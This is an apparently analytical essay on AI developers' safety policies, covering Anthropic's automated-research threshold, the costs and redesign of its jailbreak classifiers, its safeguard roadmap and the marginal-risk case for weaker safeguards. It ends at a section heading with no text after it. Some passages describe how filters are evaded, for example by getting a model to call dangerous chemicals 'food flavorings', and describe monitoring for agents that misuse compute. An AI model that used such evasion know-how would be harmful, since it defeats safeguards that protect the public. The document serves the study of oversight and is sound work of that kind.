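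The published part of the evidence comes from an index that combines many benchmarks. Scores on it rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (interval 1.5 to 2.8), but other assumptions about task difficulty give results from 1.1 to 2.9. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the estimate of 1.9 had been about 1.7 before METR included unreleased models, and that someone who saw only the public models could have mistaken the acceleration for a single jump.

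METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence its evaluators found most informative. Anthropic's reason, which is plausible, was that the material could help other developers speed up. Outsiders can't check the redacted evidence, so they have to trust METR's judgement on the most important question.

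### Had Anthropic crossed the line by October?

Cotra, who had not seen the redacted material, concluded from METR's published report that Anthropic had. The answer depends partly on what "double" refers to. METR's subjective estimate is that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the increase in pace by October. If the pace had exactly doubled, from 1 to 2, the calculation would be:

pace without AI: 2 − 0.8 × (2 − 1) = 1.2

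speed-up from AI: 2 / 1.2 ≈ 1.7

Progress would be twice as fast as before but only 1.7 times as fast as Anthropic would expect without AI. The threshold requires a doubling on both comparisons, so METR's central estimates fall slightly short of it. If the pace had tripled, the same calculation would give 3 / 1.4 ≈ 2.1, which is above the threshold. METR considered both cases possible.

The choice of baseline adds more doubt, because Anthropic's relatively slow stretch before late 2025 may exaggerate the later increase. The threshold requires a comparison with its fastest extended period. Benchmarks also measure tasks with clear answers, while much research consists of deciding what to try next. On the published evidence, Anthropic was too close to the threshold by October for anyone to say confidently whether it had crossed it.

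### The determination of November 10

Anthropic did not need to settle that question, because its definition allows it to act on progress it expects. Zinner traces how Anthropic's statements changed over two weeks, through three versions of its prospectus. On 26 October, Anthropic warned investors that it might not recognise a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November, it added that this had already occurred and that it might "imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, it said it had met the threshold because of its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not what it had observed from current ones.

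Anthropic said in its system card for Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, that the model did not seem close to replacing all of the company's researchers. Anthropic did not think the model had met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". METR (2026) also thought Mythos 5.2 was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research, but called it a substantial step beyond Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. METR had formed this view by 23 September, before it finished its wider investigation, and Anthropic was able to edit the published summary.

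Acting on expectations makes sense for this threat because benchmarks show faster progress only after the research behind it is finished. A company that waited for proof would decide too late. But expectations are harder for outsiders to examine. Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when, and its redactions prevented METR from describing the forecasts METR had seen. A company writing a prospectus has a legal reason to disclose such a risk, and perhaps a commercial reason to appear to be advancing quickly.

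### What crossing the threshold triggers

Anthropic's policy sets out what the company plans to do at this threshold:

- **Security:** complete ambitious research projects aimed at stopping the world's best-resourced attackers.
- **Logging:** keep central records of all critical AI-development work, and use AI to search them for security threats, worrying behaviour by staff or models, and training that departs from the published principles for its models.
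- **Alignment:** assess its models' tendencies systematically, using adversarial tests and interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings.
- **Red-teaming:** become better at finding jailbreaks than all the participants in its bug bounties combined.
- **Reporting:** publish its progress and findings in Risk Reports, with external review.

The red-teaming goal may be close to being met for biology, where Anthropic's automated system beat or tied the best human entry in every comparison. The security goal is much further from being met. Anthropic describes this list as a summary of commitments made elsewhere, not as extra plans for when a model crosses the threshold.

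Anthropic must obtain a full external review only if a Risk Report leaves out important information and covers a model that has itself crossed the threshold, which is a narrower condition than the list suggests. The November determination was about the company's expected progress, so it is unclear whether any existing model has crossed it. Anthropic could argue that none has and that its next report needs no review. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can request a review anyway, although Mowshowitz noted that it had not done so for the August report.

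Crossing the threshold does not by itself stop training or delay a release, whereas a similar finding under the May 2025 policy could have forced a pause. It also does not require Anthropic to reach SL4 security or to show that malicious insiders couldn't use its models to cause a catastrophe, because those are recommendations to the whole industry. Anthropic promises to delay development only in certain situations that depend on its competitors. In the filing, Anthropic said it was still evaluating the implications of its determination.

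### OpenAI, Google and a proposed minimum

OpenAI and Google each use two levels for automated research. The table lists OpenAI's levels from its 2025 framework and Google's from the September 2025 version of its framework.

| Developer | Lower level | Upper level |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | None | Models could replace all its researchers at up to five times the cost, or progress doubles |
| OpenAI | Equivalent to giving every researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | A superhuman research agent, or a generation of improvement in one-fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months |
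| Google | AI has substantially accelerated AI progress beyond historical rates | AI can fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, at comparable cost |

OpenAI's upper level requires a much greater speed-up than Anthropic's threshold. On Anthropic's illustrative baseline of ninefold annual growth, five years' progress in one year would be growth of 9^5, or about 59,000 times, compared with 81 times for Anthropic's threshold. Reaching OpenAI's upper level, Critical, would halt further development until OpenAI had specified adequate safeguards. Anthropic's threshold would be reached earlier but has weaker consequences. Google's lower level might be reached earlier still, but its definition uses the word "substantially" without giving a number.

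The three companies also treat misalignment differently. OpenAI has no capability threshold for it and lists related abilities, such as undermining safeguards, as subjects for research. Google has misalignment thresholds, which also cover high-risk internal use.

Joshua Clymer, Isabella Duan and colleagues suggested a common floor in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025). Their four recommendations apply once AI agents significantly automate or accelerate AI development, which could happen well before progress doubles:

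1. Developers should thoroughly understand the safety-critical details of how they train and test their systems, even as AI takes over the work.
2. They should be able to detect AI agents that seriously misuse the company's computing power, for example by starting unauthorised training.
3. They should quickly tell their home governments about potentially catastrophic risks that emerge from automated research.
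4. They should prevent insiders and outsiders from stealing critical AI software if AI could rapidly improve it.

Anthropic's logging plan addresses the second recommendation, and its security projects begin to address the fourth. For this threshold, Anthropic plans to publish reports but doesn't promise to notify a government quickly. Reports every three to six months could be too slow if research is accelerating.

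The first recommendation may be the hardest to meet. Anthropic warned in its filing that, as Claude does more of the work, the company may lose sight of some processes, making them hard for any group of people to understand and control. Complete logs would record what the models did, but people would still have to understand the logs, and Anthropic plans to use AI for much of the reading.

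## What safeguards cost and how developers' feedback changes recommendations

Logs are of little use unless someone or something reads them, which costs money. When OpenAI released Astra in September 2026, it extended its monitoring for misaligned behaviour to all external use of the model with tools. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), this came "with significant compute cost", but OpenAI gave no figure.

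An evaluator or policy drafter can use a threat model to work out which safeguard would help, but usually has to ask the developer what it would cost. The developer knows its own systems best, but it also has a reason to overstate the cost because it has to pay it.

### Six kinds of cost

Computing is the easiest cost to measure, and Anthropic has published the most about it. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) reports that the company's first deployable filters against jailbreaks added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the guarded model. The filters cut the share of machine-written jailbreaks that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%.

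The second drawback is that safeguards wrongly refuse some requests. The same filters raised refusals on Anthropic's chat service by 0.38 percentage points, or about one extra refusal in every 260 requests. Anthropic's most impressive evidence of robustness came from a different system, a prototype that people attacked for more than 3,000 hours, competing for rewards of up to $15,000. They found no universal jailbreak, but Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the prototype as refusing too much and needing too much computing. Anthropic used automated attacks to test the version that refuses less and needs less computing.

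An average refusal rate also doesn't show who gets refused. Most people never ask about virology, so a filter can refuse few requests overall and still make a model useless to virologists. Anthropic accepted many mistaken blocks in biology when it released Fable 5, because misuse could be catastrophic.

Staff time is harder to count. Karnofsky says that many departments had to work on the ASL-3 filters. Engineers built them into the product and kept their costs low as the product changed. Other staff handled complaints, judged requests for exemptions, and made sure that partners selling Anthropic's models ran the same filters. In a small company, a security requirement could occupy everyone. One person told Painter that meeting such requirements might mean taking a team of 30 off its research.

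Strict security also slows research, and good figures are scarcest for this effect. Anthropic built small prototypes of its work under extreme security, partly to learn how much productivity it would lose. Its October 2026 update describes the prototypes but not the size of the loss. RAND's account of what SL5 would require lists measures without pricing them.

Finally, safeguards can delay releases and drive customers away. Astra came out 27 days after OpenAI's first warning about it, which gives some idea of the delay a developer will accept. Customers may leave if a safeguard affects their privacy. Anthropic promises many of them that it won't keep any of their data, but Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) acknowledges that doing this for everyone would make misuse much harder to detect. If Anthropic kept more data, it would catch more attackers but probably lose some business.

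### How the filters became cheaper

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic reduced the extra computation its filters require from 23.7% to roughly 1% within about a year.

The developers first made the filters stronger. The original design checked questions and answers separately, so an attacker could get the model to call dangerous chemicals "food flavorings" and the answer would look harmless. A single classifier that read the question and answer together caught more of these tricks but cost 50% more to run.

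To save money, the researchers put a weaker classifier in front of it, at about a third of the cost. The weak classifier reads everything and passes about 10% of traffic to the strong one. If the strong classifier costs 1 unit to run on all traffic, the pair costs:

1/3 + (0.1 × 1) ≈ 0.43 units

The weak classifier accounts for about 77% of this computation because it has to read everything. The researchers therefore replaced it with a probe, a small calculation on numbers that the guarded model already produces as it writes. In their example with Google's Gemma models, a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token (a word or part of one), compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier. The final system passes about 5.5% of traffic to a second stage that combines the probe with a classifier.

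| System | Computing cost (first design = 100) | Serious jailbreaks found per million attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters for questions and answers | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for both | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Weak classifier, then strong one | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The fall in computing cost is large and easy to check against the earlier figure:

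3.5% of 23.7% ≈ 0.8%

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* gives a similar figure, about 1%, for traffic to Claude Opus 4.0. The same filter would add a larger percentage to the running cost of a cheaper model.

The evidence that the system using the least compute is also the strongest is much weaker. Testers found one serious jailbreak in about 198,000 attempts. At the rate for the weak-and-strong pair, they would have found 1.7 on average, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The systems also guarded different models, and Anthropic changed some of the test questions. The results suggest that the filters came to need far less compute, with no sign of becoming easier for human testers to beat. Anthropic's later automated attacks did better than people against its production filters.

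The size of the improvement in refusals also depends on the baseline. Anthropic reports an 87% drop in the refusal rate, from 0.38% to 0.05%. But Cunningham and colleagues measured 0.073% for their own version of the first design, and the drop from that rate to 0.05% is only about a third.

*Exstill* (2026), which compares how Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI screen their traffic, points out that each saving has a drawback. For example, in a two-stage system, an attack that the first stage misses never reaches the strong classifier. But others besides Anthropic have found probes useful. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) cites several other studies in which probes worked as a first line of defence, and one in which they resisted attacks written in cipher better than language models did.

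### What happens to a proposal

A safeguard usually goes through these steps between a threat model and everyday use:

1. An evaluator or drafter proposes a safeguard that acts on a step in the threat model.
2. The developer reports what it would cost and whether its staff can build it in time.
3. Whoever writes the policy keeps the proposal, narrows it, delays it or replaces it. For a company's own framework, this is the developer itself.
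4. The developer uses the safeguard and learns whether it is cheaper, or less useful, than expected.

Anthropic kept requiring strong filters against biological misuse, and about a year later the filters needed only a fraction of the extra compute they had needed at first. If Anthropic had dropped the requirement in early 2025 because a 23.7% increase in compute was too much, it would have had less reason to develop the more efficient version.

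In August 2026, Anthropic narrowed the biology filters on Fable 5, cutting blocks by about 85% while still barring dual-use work such as virology and toxicology (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). It also made mistaken blocks less disruptive by giving most blocked users an answer from a weaker model instead of a refusal. Anthropic still uses this arrangement with Fable 5.2 and is trying to reduce false positives further. Its 2025 decision to exclude sophisticated insiders from ASL-3 security also narrowed its safeguards, but with a weaker justification.

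In May 2026 Anthropic postponed the target date for its prototype of work under extreme security from 15 May to 30 September. This let the same people work on ordinary security improvements across the company, which Anthropic expected to do more good.

In another project, Anthropic kept its aim but changed its method. It had planned to develop "provable inference", a way to prove that an output came from a particular set of model weights, so that attackers could not secretly alter a model. After building a prototype, it decided that strict proof was a narrower approach than it needed, and it now pursues "inference verification" by any method that gives high assurance. During this work, it began signing all the text that its models process internally, which has caught one harmless fault.

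Finally, experience can show that a safeguard adds too little to justify the work. Anthropic reviewed a representative sample of its later-stage training data for conflicts with the principles it publishes for Claude. Neither that review nor a recent repeat found anything that existing checks had missed, so Anthropic no longer runs it routinely. Stopping was sensible because the review duplicated other work, but the same results wouldn't justify dropping a check meant to catch rare failures, since such a check finds nothing most of the time.

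### Why Anthropic tests less often

In 2024, Anthropic decided to test models every six months instead of every three. In its review of the policy's first year, it disclosed that it had finished its latest tests three days late. It said the extra time had let staff get more out of the models, which improved the tests, and that a longer interval would avoid rushed work.

The review partly supports the complaint about quality, because some tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's ability, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. A hurried test that underestimates a model can be worse than no test, because it gives false reassurance. But if three more days improved the tests, that is a better argument for a short grace period than for three more months. Anthropic could also have assigned more people to the work.

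The longer interval leaves more time for a model to become dangerous unnoticed. Anthropic's later illustration of normal progress is ninefold growth in a year, counting both computing power and better methods. At that pace, growth between tests would be:

three months: 9^(1/4) ≈ 1.7 times

six months: 9^(1/2) = 3 times

Both figures are below the sixfold safety buffer in Anthropic's first policy. If the pace of progress doubled, to 81-fold a year, growth would be 3 times in three months and 9 times in six, so the six-month figure would exceed the buffer. The 2024 policy partly addressed this by also requiring tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute. At the doubled pace, that rule would require tests about every four months.

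Anthropic admitted that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish the sixfold buffer, and that it could not confidently predict such a buffer with its methods. The change in timing therefore seems defensible for 2024, provided the compute rule worked as intended. It would be harder to defend in a period of rapid acceleration.

### Karnofsky's account of achievable goals

Karnofsky helped METR devise these policies in 2023 and led Anthropic's 2026 rewrite. In the original scheme, drafters worked out what would make a risk low and required it. He suspected that no company could meet some of the requirements, such as protecting model weights from states if very advanced AI arrived soon.

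He went along with them partly because he assumed that companies knew better than he did what was achievable, and would push back on the rest. He also thought that some things that looked impossible might turn out to be possible, and that it was useful for people to agree on what was desirable, start working towards it and eventually "figure something out". He did not expect people to come to see Anthropic's policy as a set of hard promises by one company. That perception made the policy very difficult to revise. He began pushing for the rewrite in February 2025, a year before it appeared.

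Karnofsky considers protection against jailbreaks under ASL-3 a partial success. The goal was ambitious but proved achievable. Because Anthropic's leadership had publicly adopted it, people with other priorities cooperated. He isn't sure the result was worth the effort, and wonders whether moderate protection on more topics might have been better than very strong protection on a few.

ASL-3 security had mixed results. Some staff thought it had to stop sophisticated employees with access to the weights, a goal he calls unrealistic in the time they had. Others thought it didn't have to, and he believes Anthropic probably met that easier standard even without its new limits on outgoing data. He worries that concentrating on the weights drew effort away from many small, dull improvements that would protect against more kinds of attack.

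ASL-4 did not work as a goal. It would probably have required protection against state-backed attackers, and Anthropic's leaders thought models might need it within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to meet that deadline without pausing development, possibly for years, or restricting the models so much that the effect would be similar. Staff could gamble on long shots or improve security gradually and hope that they would not need ASL-4 soon, and they no longer felt the urgency that had driven the work on ASL-3.

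The unreachable goal also affected how Anthropic judged its models. If the company had found that a model had passed one of the upper thresholds, its policy would have required it to pause or slow down alone. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models lacked the relevant abilities or that safeguards were on track, though he doesn't think the company reached unreasonable conclusions.

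He now wants as much risk reduction as possible "per unit of business pain". He worries that excessive demands waste the time of the people who care most about safety, lead others to follow the letter of a rule while ignoring its purpose, and turn people against safety work in general. He thinks drafters should make firm commitments only where they can be confident that keeping them will still be a good idea later. On separate grounds, he also opposes a commitment to slow down alone while rivals continue.

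Karnofsky was defending a policy he had largely written for his employer, so his account needs some outside support. METR criticized slanted wording in Anthropic's February 2026 staff survey, which fits his account, although carelessness could explain the wording as well as pressure could. In November, Anthropic announced that it had crossed the automated-research threshold, at a time when doing so no longer required a pause. We would expect this if Karnofsky's account is right, but the company was also about to sell shares and had legal reasons to disclose the risk.

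If the heavy consequences of crossing a threshold distort a developer's judgement, one remedy is to reduce those consequences, as Anthropic did. Another is to have outside assessors make the judgement. They would not face the same pressure, so the consequences could stay as they are.

### The Frontier Safety Roadmap and its record

Since February 2026, Anthropic has set out its goals for better safeguards in a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which covers security, safeguards against misuse, alignment and policy. Staff choose goals that are ambitious but achievable, give most of them target dates, and often state how confident they are of meeting them. The goals are public but not binding. Anthropic promises to report whether it met them and to try not to lower goals just because it missed them. Employees, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust see the full roadmap, and the public sees a redacted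 version.

The table shows the main goals as they stood on 19 October 2026.

| Goal | Target date | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Choose and begin ambitious security projects | 1 April 2026 | Done by 2 April |
| Write a report on keeping customers' data | 1 April 2026 | Done on 29 March; no further goal set |
| Propose policies for governments | 1 July 2026 | Done by 8 July |
| Prototype work under extreme security | 15 May, later 30 September 2026 | "Broadly achieved", but with little work on physical security |
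| Prototype a way to trace outputs to a set of weights | 30 September 2026 | Done |
| Check training and models against Claude's published principles | 1 October 2026 | Retired, with less adversarial testing than planned |
| Beat bug-bounty participants at finding jailbreaks | 1 January 2027 | Done on 6 October 2026 |
| Investigate attacks automatically | 1 January 2027 | Open |
| Keep and analyse central records of AI development | 1 January 2027 | Open |
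| Make a wide range of security improvements | 1 July 2027 | Open |

Anthropic also set two policy goals in October. By 15 December 2026, it plans to publish a proposal on placing independent evaluators inside AI companies. By 15 January 2027, it will either publish options for governments to control the pace of AI development or explain why it decided not to publish them.

This is a respectable record for eight months, although several of the early goals only required Anthropic to write or start something. The jailbreak-finding system is the strongest result because Anthropic had only moderate confidence in it, finished almost three months early, and published a comparison that could have been unfavorable. The retired alignment goal is the weakest, since Anthropic withdrew it after the target date with part of the work undone. Anthropic did explain why, and readers can use its archive to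 compare the old wording with the result.

A more serious problem is that the danger may arrive before a company finishes its work, even if the dates it set were achievable. Anthropic had thought its models might reach the automated-research threshold as soon as early 2027, and expected to have met most of its goals by then. It declared the threshold met on 10 November 2026. In the latest update before that date, the goals for central records and automated investigations were both still open.

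Mowshowitz objects that these are not commitments. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he writes that Anthropic promises a good argument for safety and also decides what counts as one. GovAI, a research centre for AI governance, is more favourable in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. It would rather a company be honest about its limits than make promises it won't keep. But it worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises without adopting anything like the Roadmap or the Risk Reports.

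### Should recommendations bend to cost?

The argument for adjusting safeguards to their cost runs roughly as follows:

1. Money and staff for safety are limited, so an expensive safeguard can displace several better ones.
2. Developers know more than drafters about what a safeguard costs.
3. Developers carry out demands they can meet, and evade or abandon those they can't.
4. Drafters should therefore adjust their recommendations to what developers report.

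Staff limits are real in the short run because security engineers take time to hire, and Anthropic moved people from its secure prototype to more ordinary work. Over a year or more, though, a developer chooses its safety budget. A developer that says it can afford only one of two safeguards may mean it would rather spend the money on training a larger model.

Developers know their own costs better than outsiders, but they gain by overstating them. If a high estimate persuades a drafter to drop a safeguard, the developer avoids its whole cost, and nobody finds out what that cost would have been. Developers can also make honest mistakes. Anthropic's filters became over 20 times cheaper in about a year. In May 2026 the company doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years, but by October it planned to run some finished models in isolated environments soon. This wasn't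 a complete reversal, because running a finished model in isolation is easier than doing research there, but it shows that a drafter should not treat "not feasible" as permanent.

Anthropic's experience with ASL-3 and ASL-4 supports the claim that developers work harder on achievable demands. But this evidence comes from one company, and OpenAI's experience with Astra suggests otherwise. OpenAI had no written standard for Critical models, yet it tightened Astra's safeguards within weeks. Once a valuable model depended on meeting a demand that had looked unmanageable, OpenAI made progress, although it never faced a delay of years.

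The cost of a safeguard doesn't change how much protection the threat requires, though it is a good reason to change a schedule, look for a cheaper method or decide which work to do first. If only SL4 security would stop the thieves in a threat model, SL3 is insufficient, however expensive SL4 is. The developer can delay the model, keep looking for another way to stop the thieves, or say openly that the risk remains.

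Anthropic's policy lists the company's own promises separately from its recommendations to the industry. A regulator that copied only the promises would be basing its safety standard on what one company can afford.

"Business pain" is also a poor measure of how much a safeguard harms society. It counts customers lost to an equally safe competitor, though the public loses very little when they switch. It may give too little weight to a medical researcher whose questions the filter blocks, if that researcher brings in little revenue. And because the people a safeguard protects from a catastrophe are mostly outside the company, it can be worthwhile for society even when it isn't for the developer.

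Karnofsky would reply that a demand nobody follows doesn't reduce risk, so drafters have to consider what developers will do. This argument is strong for voluntary promises, but weaker when a government can require the safeguard or block the model's release.

### Checking a developer's figures

Drafters can ask for cost claims to be tested. A developer can run a new filter on real traffic without letting it block anything, and record how much computing it uses and which requests it would have refused. Cunningham and colleagues did this for a month before reporting their 0.05% refusal rate. An outside evaluator could ask for the same test and check a sample of the refusals, particularly those affecting biologists and security researchers.

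Developers can use a small prototype to measure how much a security measure slows work, instead of guessing. A team could do its normal work in an isolated environment for a few weeks, and the developer could report how much longer each task took. Anthropic has built the environments for such a test, so publishing the slowdown, even as a range, would be a useful next step.

Drafters can also compare developers. If one company says monitoring is too expensive and a similar company already does it, the first should explain the difference. If a drafter exempts a company from a safeguard because of its cost, the exemption should expire. A year would be a reasonable limit, given how quickly the price of Anthropic's filters fell.

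Independent reviewers could examine the claims that involve trade secrets. Under Anthropic's policy, external reviewers judge the company's reasoning about risk, recommend ways to reduce risk further and assess the redactions. Their tasks don't include checking the cost of safeguards the company rejected. Reviewers already receive an almost complete version of each Risk Report, so adding this task would require little extra disclosure.

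### Ranking four safeguards by cost

Suppose a model without safeguards would cause $1 billion of expected harm a year, and a regulator will accept no more than $150 million. All the numbers in this example are invented.

The harm comes by four routes: $540 million from the public product, $60 million from customers whose filters are off, $100 million from contractor platforms that the filters may not cover, and $300 million from theft of the weights. Each safeguard acts on only one route, so the reductions can be added together. Real safeguards overlap, so the value of each depends on which others are in place.

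| Safeguard, best value first | Cost per year | Harm prevented per year | Harm prevented per dollar | Harm left after adding it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular tests that filters work on every route | $2 million | $80 million | $40 | $920 million |
| Filters on the public product | $20 million | $500 million | $25 | $420 million |
| Identity checks on customers without filters | $10 million | $50 million | $5 | $370 million |
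| Strong weight security | $150 million | $270 million | $1.80 | $100 million |

The ranking helps the developer decide what to do first. The developer can remove 63% of the harm by spending $32 million on the first three safeguards. The tests rank highest and cost almost nothing, although the filters prevent far more harm in total.

But the three cheapest safeguards leave $370 million of expected harm, more than twice the $150 million limit. Even if they worked perfectly, theft would still cause $300 million in harm. Only weight security brings the total below the limit, although it prevents by far the least harm per dollar of any safeguard on the list.

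The safeguard is still worth buying from the public's point of view, because it prevents $1.80 of harm for every dollar spent. The developer may disagree if it would bear only a tenth of the harm from theft, because it would then be spending $150 million a year to save itself $27 million.

The developer could also change the recommendation by exaggerating the cost. If it reported $300 million, weight security would appear to prevent only 90 cents of harm per dollar spent, and a drafter who relied on that figure would remove weight security from the list. The expected harm would stay at $370 million, and the regulator's limit would have no effect.

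## Whether rivals' behaviour justifies weaker safeguards

A developer that wants to avoid an expensive safeguard can point to its rivals as well as the expense. It can argue that if a rival offers an equally capable model without the safeguard, attackers can use that model, and the careful developer gives up money and speed for nothing. OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety policies both include versions of this argument. Anthropic's version replaced what many people had understood as a promise to pause, and critics were still attacking the change in November 2026.

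### Two companies and one filter

A model's absolute risk is the harm expected from it compared with a world in which nobody offers such models. Its marginal risk is the harm it adds to a world where rivals' models are already in use.

Suppose companies A and B offer equally capable chatbots, and an attacker can use either. The table shows how much expected harm AI adds in a year. All the numbers in this example are invented.

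| | A has no filter | A has a filter |
|---|---|---|
| B has no filter | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| B has a filter | $1 billion | $100 million |

As long as A's model has no filter, a filter on B's model prevents nothing, because attackers will use A's model instead. B's model therefore has a marginal risk of zero, although its absolute risk is $1 billion. If B also leaves its model unfiltered, the marginal risk of A's model is zero for the same reason. Each company can then correctly claim that its own model adds no risk, even though the two models together add $1 billion.

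B's filter is worth more under more realistic assumptions. B may have the better model. If that model would add $1.5 billion of harm unguarded, a filter that forces attackers back to A's model saves up to $500 million. Some attackers may also never switch, because they don't know about A's model or can't get access to it. If a fifth of them would use only B's, the filter prevents:

0.2 × ($1 billion − $100 million) = $180 million

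A may also change its mind. A's filter will achieve nothing unless B has one too, so if there is a 10% chance that A will add a filter next year, B's filter has an expected value of $90 million for that year.

B can raise that chance by example. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says he asks recruits who choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down why. He says that once a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. This is his own account, but OpenAI and Google DeepMind did adopt safety frameworks within months of Anthropic's first.

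The calculation changes completely for harm that doesn't depend on an attacker choosing a model. Suppose each company uses a model internally that has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe by itself, and monitoring would cut this to 0.1%:

neither company monitors: 1 − (0.99 × 0.99) ≈ 2.0%

only B monitors: 1 − (0.99 × 0.999) ≈ 1.1%

B's monitoring reduces risk by 0.9 percentage points, about as much as it would if A did not exist, so A's carelessness gives B no reason to stop monitoring.

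### The argument for relaxing a safeguard

The case for letting rivals' behaviour weaken a safeguard goes roughly like this:

1. A rival offers, or will soon offer, an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards.
2. Attackers whom one developer blocks will use the rival's model.
3. The safeguard therefore prevents little harm.
4. The safeguard also slows the developer down.
5. If careful developers fall behind, careless ones will set the pace, and the careful ones will lose their ability to do safety research and influence the industry.
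6. A careful developer should therefore relax the safeguard.

The first premise requires knowledge that developers often lack. They can test a rival's public product, but they can't see its unreleased models or its internal monitoring. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack enough information about its competitors and will have to use its judgement. It also states in its July 2026 policy that the situation it fears, in which one developer pauses while others continue without strong safeguards, has not yet happened.

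The second premise is true of some attackers. The operators of the surveillance system that Anthropic disrupted also ran it on models hosted on site, so losing their Claude account didn't stop them. A novice who needs months of good advice may find it harder to replace a strong model with a weaker one. Even where both premises hold, the third follows only for misuse, not for sabotage by a company's own model.

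Whether the fourth premise holds depends on the safeguard. A filter that adds about 1% to computing costs hardly affects a race, whereas a pause of several years could decide it. The argument is therefore stronger against long pauses than against ordinary filters. Anthropic promises in its policy to keep the ASL-3 protections whatever its rivals do, which is consistent with this.

The fifth premise is the hardest to test, partly because every developer can regard itself as the careful one. A company that matches a careless rival in both speed and safeguards is no longer careful, and the world gains little if it stays ahead. The premise is stronger if the company keeps most of its safeguards and drops only the one that would put it far behind. Short delays, like the one before OpenAI released Astra, seem tolerable.

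### Escape clauses from 2023 to 2025

METR's 2023 proposal already contained an exception for careless rivals. A developer could continue if it believed that others' development posed unacceptably high risks and it had exhausted other ways to prevent them, including intensive lobbying for regulation. It would have to tell its employees, its board and governments that it was using the exception and that its own development was no longer safe. It would also have to keep testing its models and prioritise protective measures.

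Anthropic's clause became broader over time, according to GovAI. In 2023 the company reserved the right to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. In a footnote to the second version of the policy, Anthropic said it might lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection. It would then also press the US government to act.

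OpenAI added a provision to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. It applies if OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that another company has developed or released a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then adjust the safeguards it requires for that capability, on three conditions:

- It judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
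- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other company's, and shares information to support this claim.

The last condition demands little if the rival has no safeguards, because almost anything is more protective than nothing. The first does most of the work, and OpenAI decides for itself whether it has met it. Small increases can also add up. If ten adjustments across the industry each raised the risk by 2%, nobody might call any of them meaningful, but the total would be:

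1.02^10 ≈ 1.22, or a 22% increase

OpenAI also considers rivals in its ordinary decisions about whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. Its Safety Advisory Group takes into account the baseline risk from other companies' models that have crossed the same threshold. OpenAI doesn't attach the three conditions to this step, so a rival's unguarded model could lead the group to judge OpenAI's safeguards sufficient without any public acknowledgement.

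### What Anthropic changed in February 2026

Anthropic rewrote its policy in response to a collective action problem, in which no company can achieve alone what all of them could achieve together. Its earlier policy aimed to reduce the absolute risk from its own models to an acceptable level. The company now argues that the risk from all developers' models is what matters to society, and that one developer pausing alone could increase that risk. It therefore separates its own promises from its recommendations to the industry.

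GovAI describes this as a change of starting point. Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards and could weaken them if its rivals were lax. It now starts from weaker safeguards and will strengthen them if its rivals are careful or if it has a clear lead. The change matters most when nobody knows what the rivals are doing, because the weaker safeguards then stay in place, whereas the old policy would have kept the stronger ones.

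An appendix sets out the promises that depend on competitors. In these promises, a "highly capable" model is one that has crossed Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| **Anthropic leads.** It has developed, or is about to develop, a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will do so soon | It will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, along the lines of its industry recommendations. It will delay development and deployment as needed, unless it stops believing that it has a significant lead |
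| **Its rivals are demonstrably safe.** It has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable frontier model, now or soon, can make strong arguments that catastrophic risk is contained | It will match or exceed these competitors' overall reduction of risk, as far as it can tell. It will delay development and deployment as needed until it can |
| **One rival has a better safeguard.** It has strong evidence that the safeguard is significantly better than its own, and could adopt it at similar or lower cost | It will make a significant effort to match or exceed that standard, but won't necessarily delay anything |

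Anthropic will rarely be able to show that it leads. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes Amodei as writing that leading American companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". Anthropic's promise to delay if its rivals are safe requires strong evidence about every rival, so a single secretive or careless company can keep it from applying. Anthropic has promised to delay in the two easiest cases, when it has no close rival and when all its rivals are careful. In a close race with one careless competitor, it says only that it would strongly consider pausing.

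Anthropic must also meet extra requirements if it finds that the absolute risk from the whole industry is high and relies partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead. Its Risk Report must then:

- compare its models and safeguards with those of its competitors
- explain how the comparison affected its assessment
- set out the benefits of continuing
- describe what it has done to alert the public and encourage regulation

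If marginal risk plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve the report, in addition to the executives. This makes it harder for executives to excuse a dangerous release by citing a rival's behaviour. The policy doesn't specify who decides whether the role is major.

### Did Anthropic break a promise?

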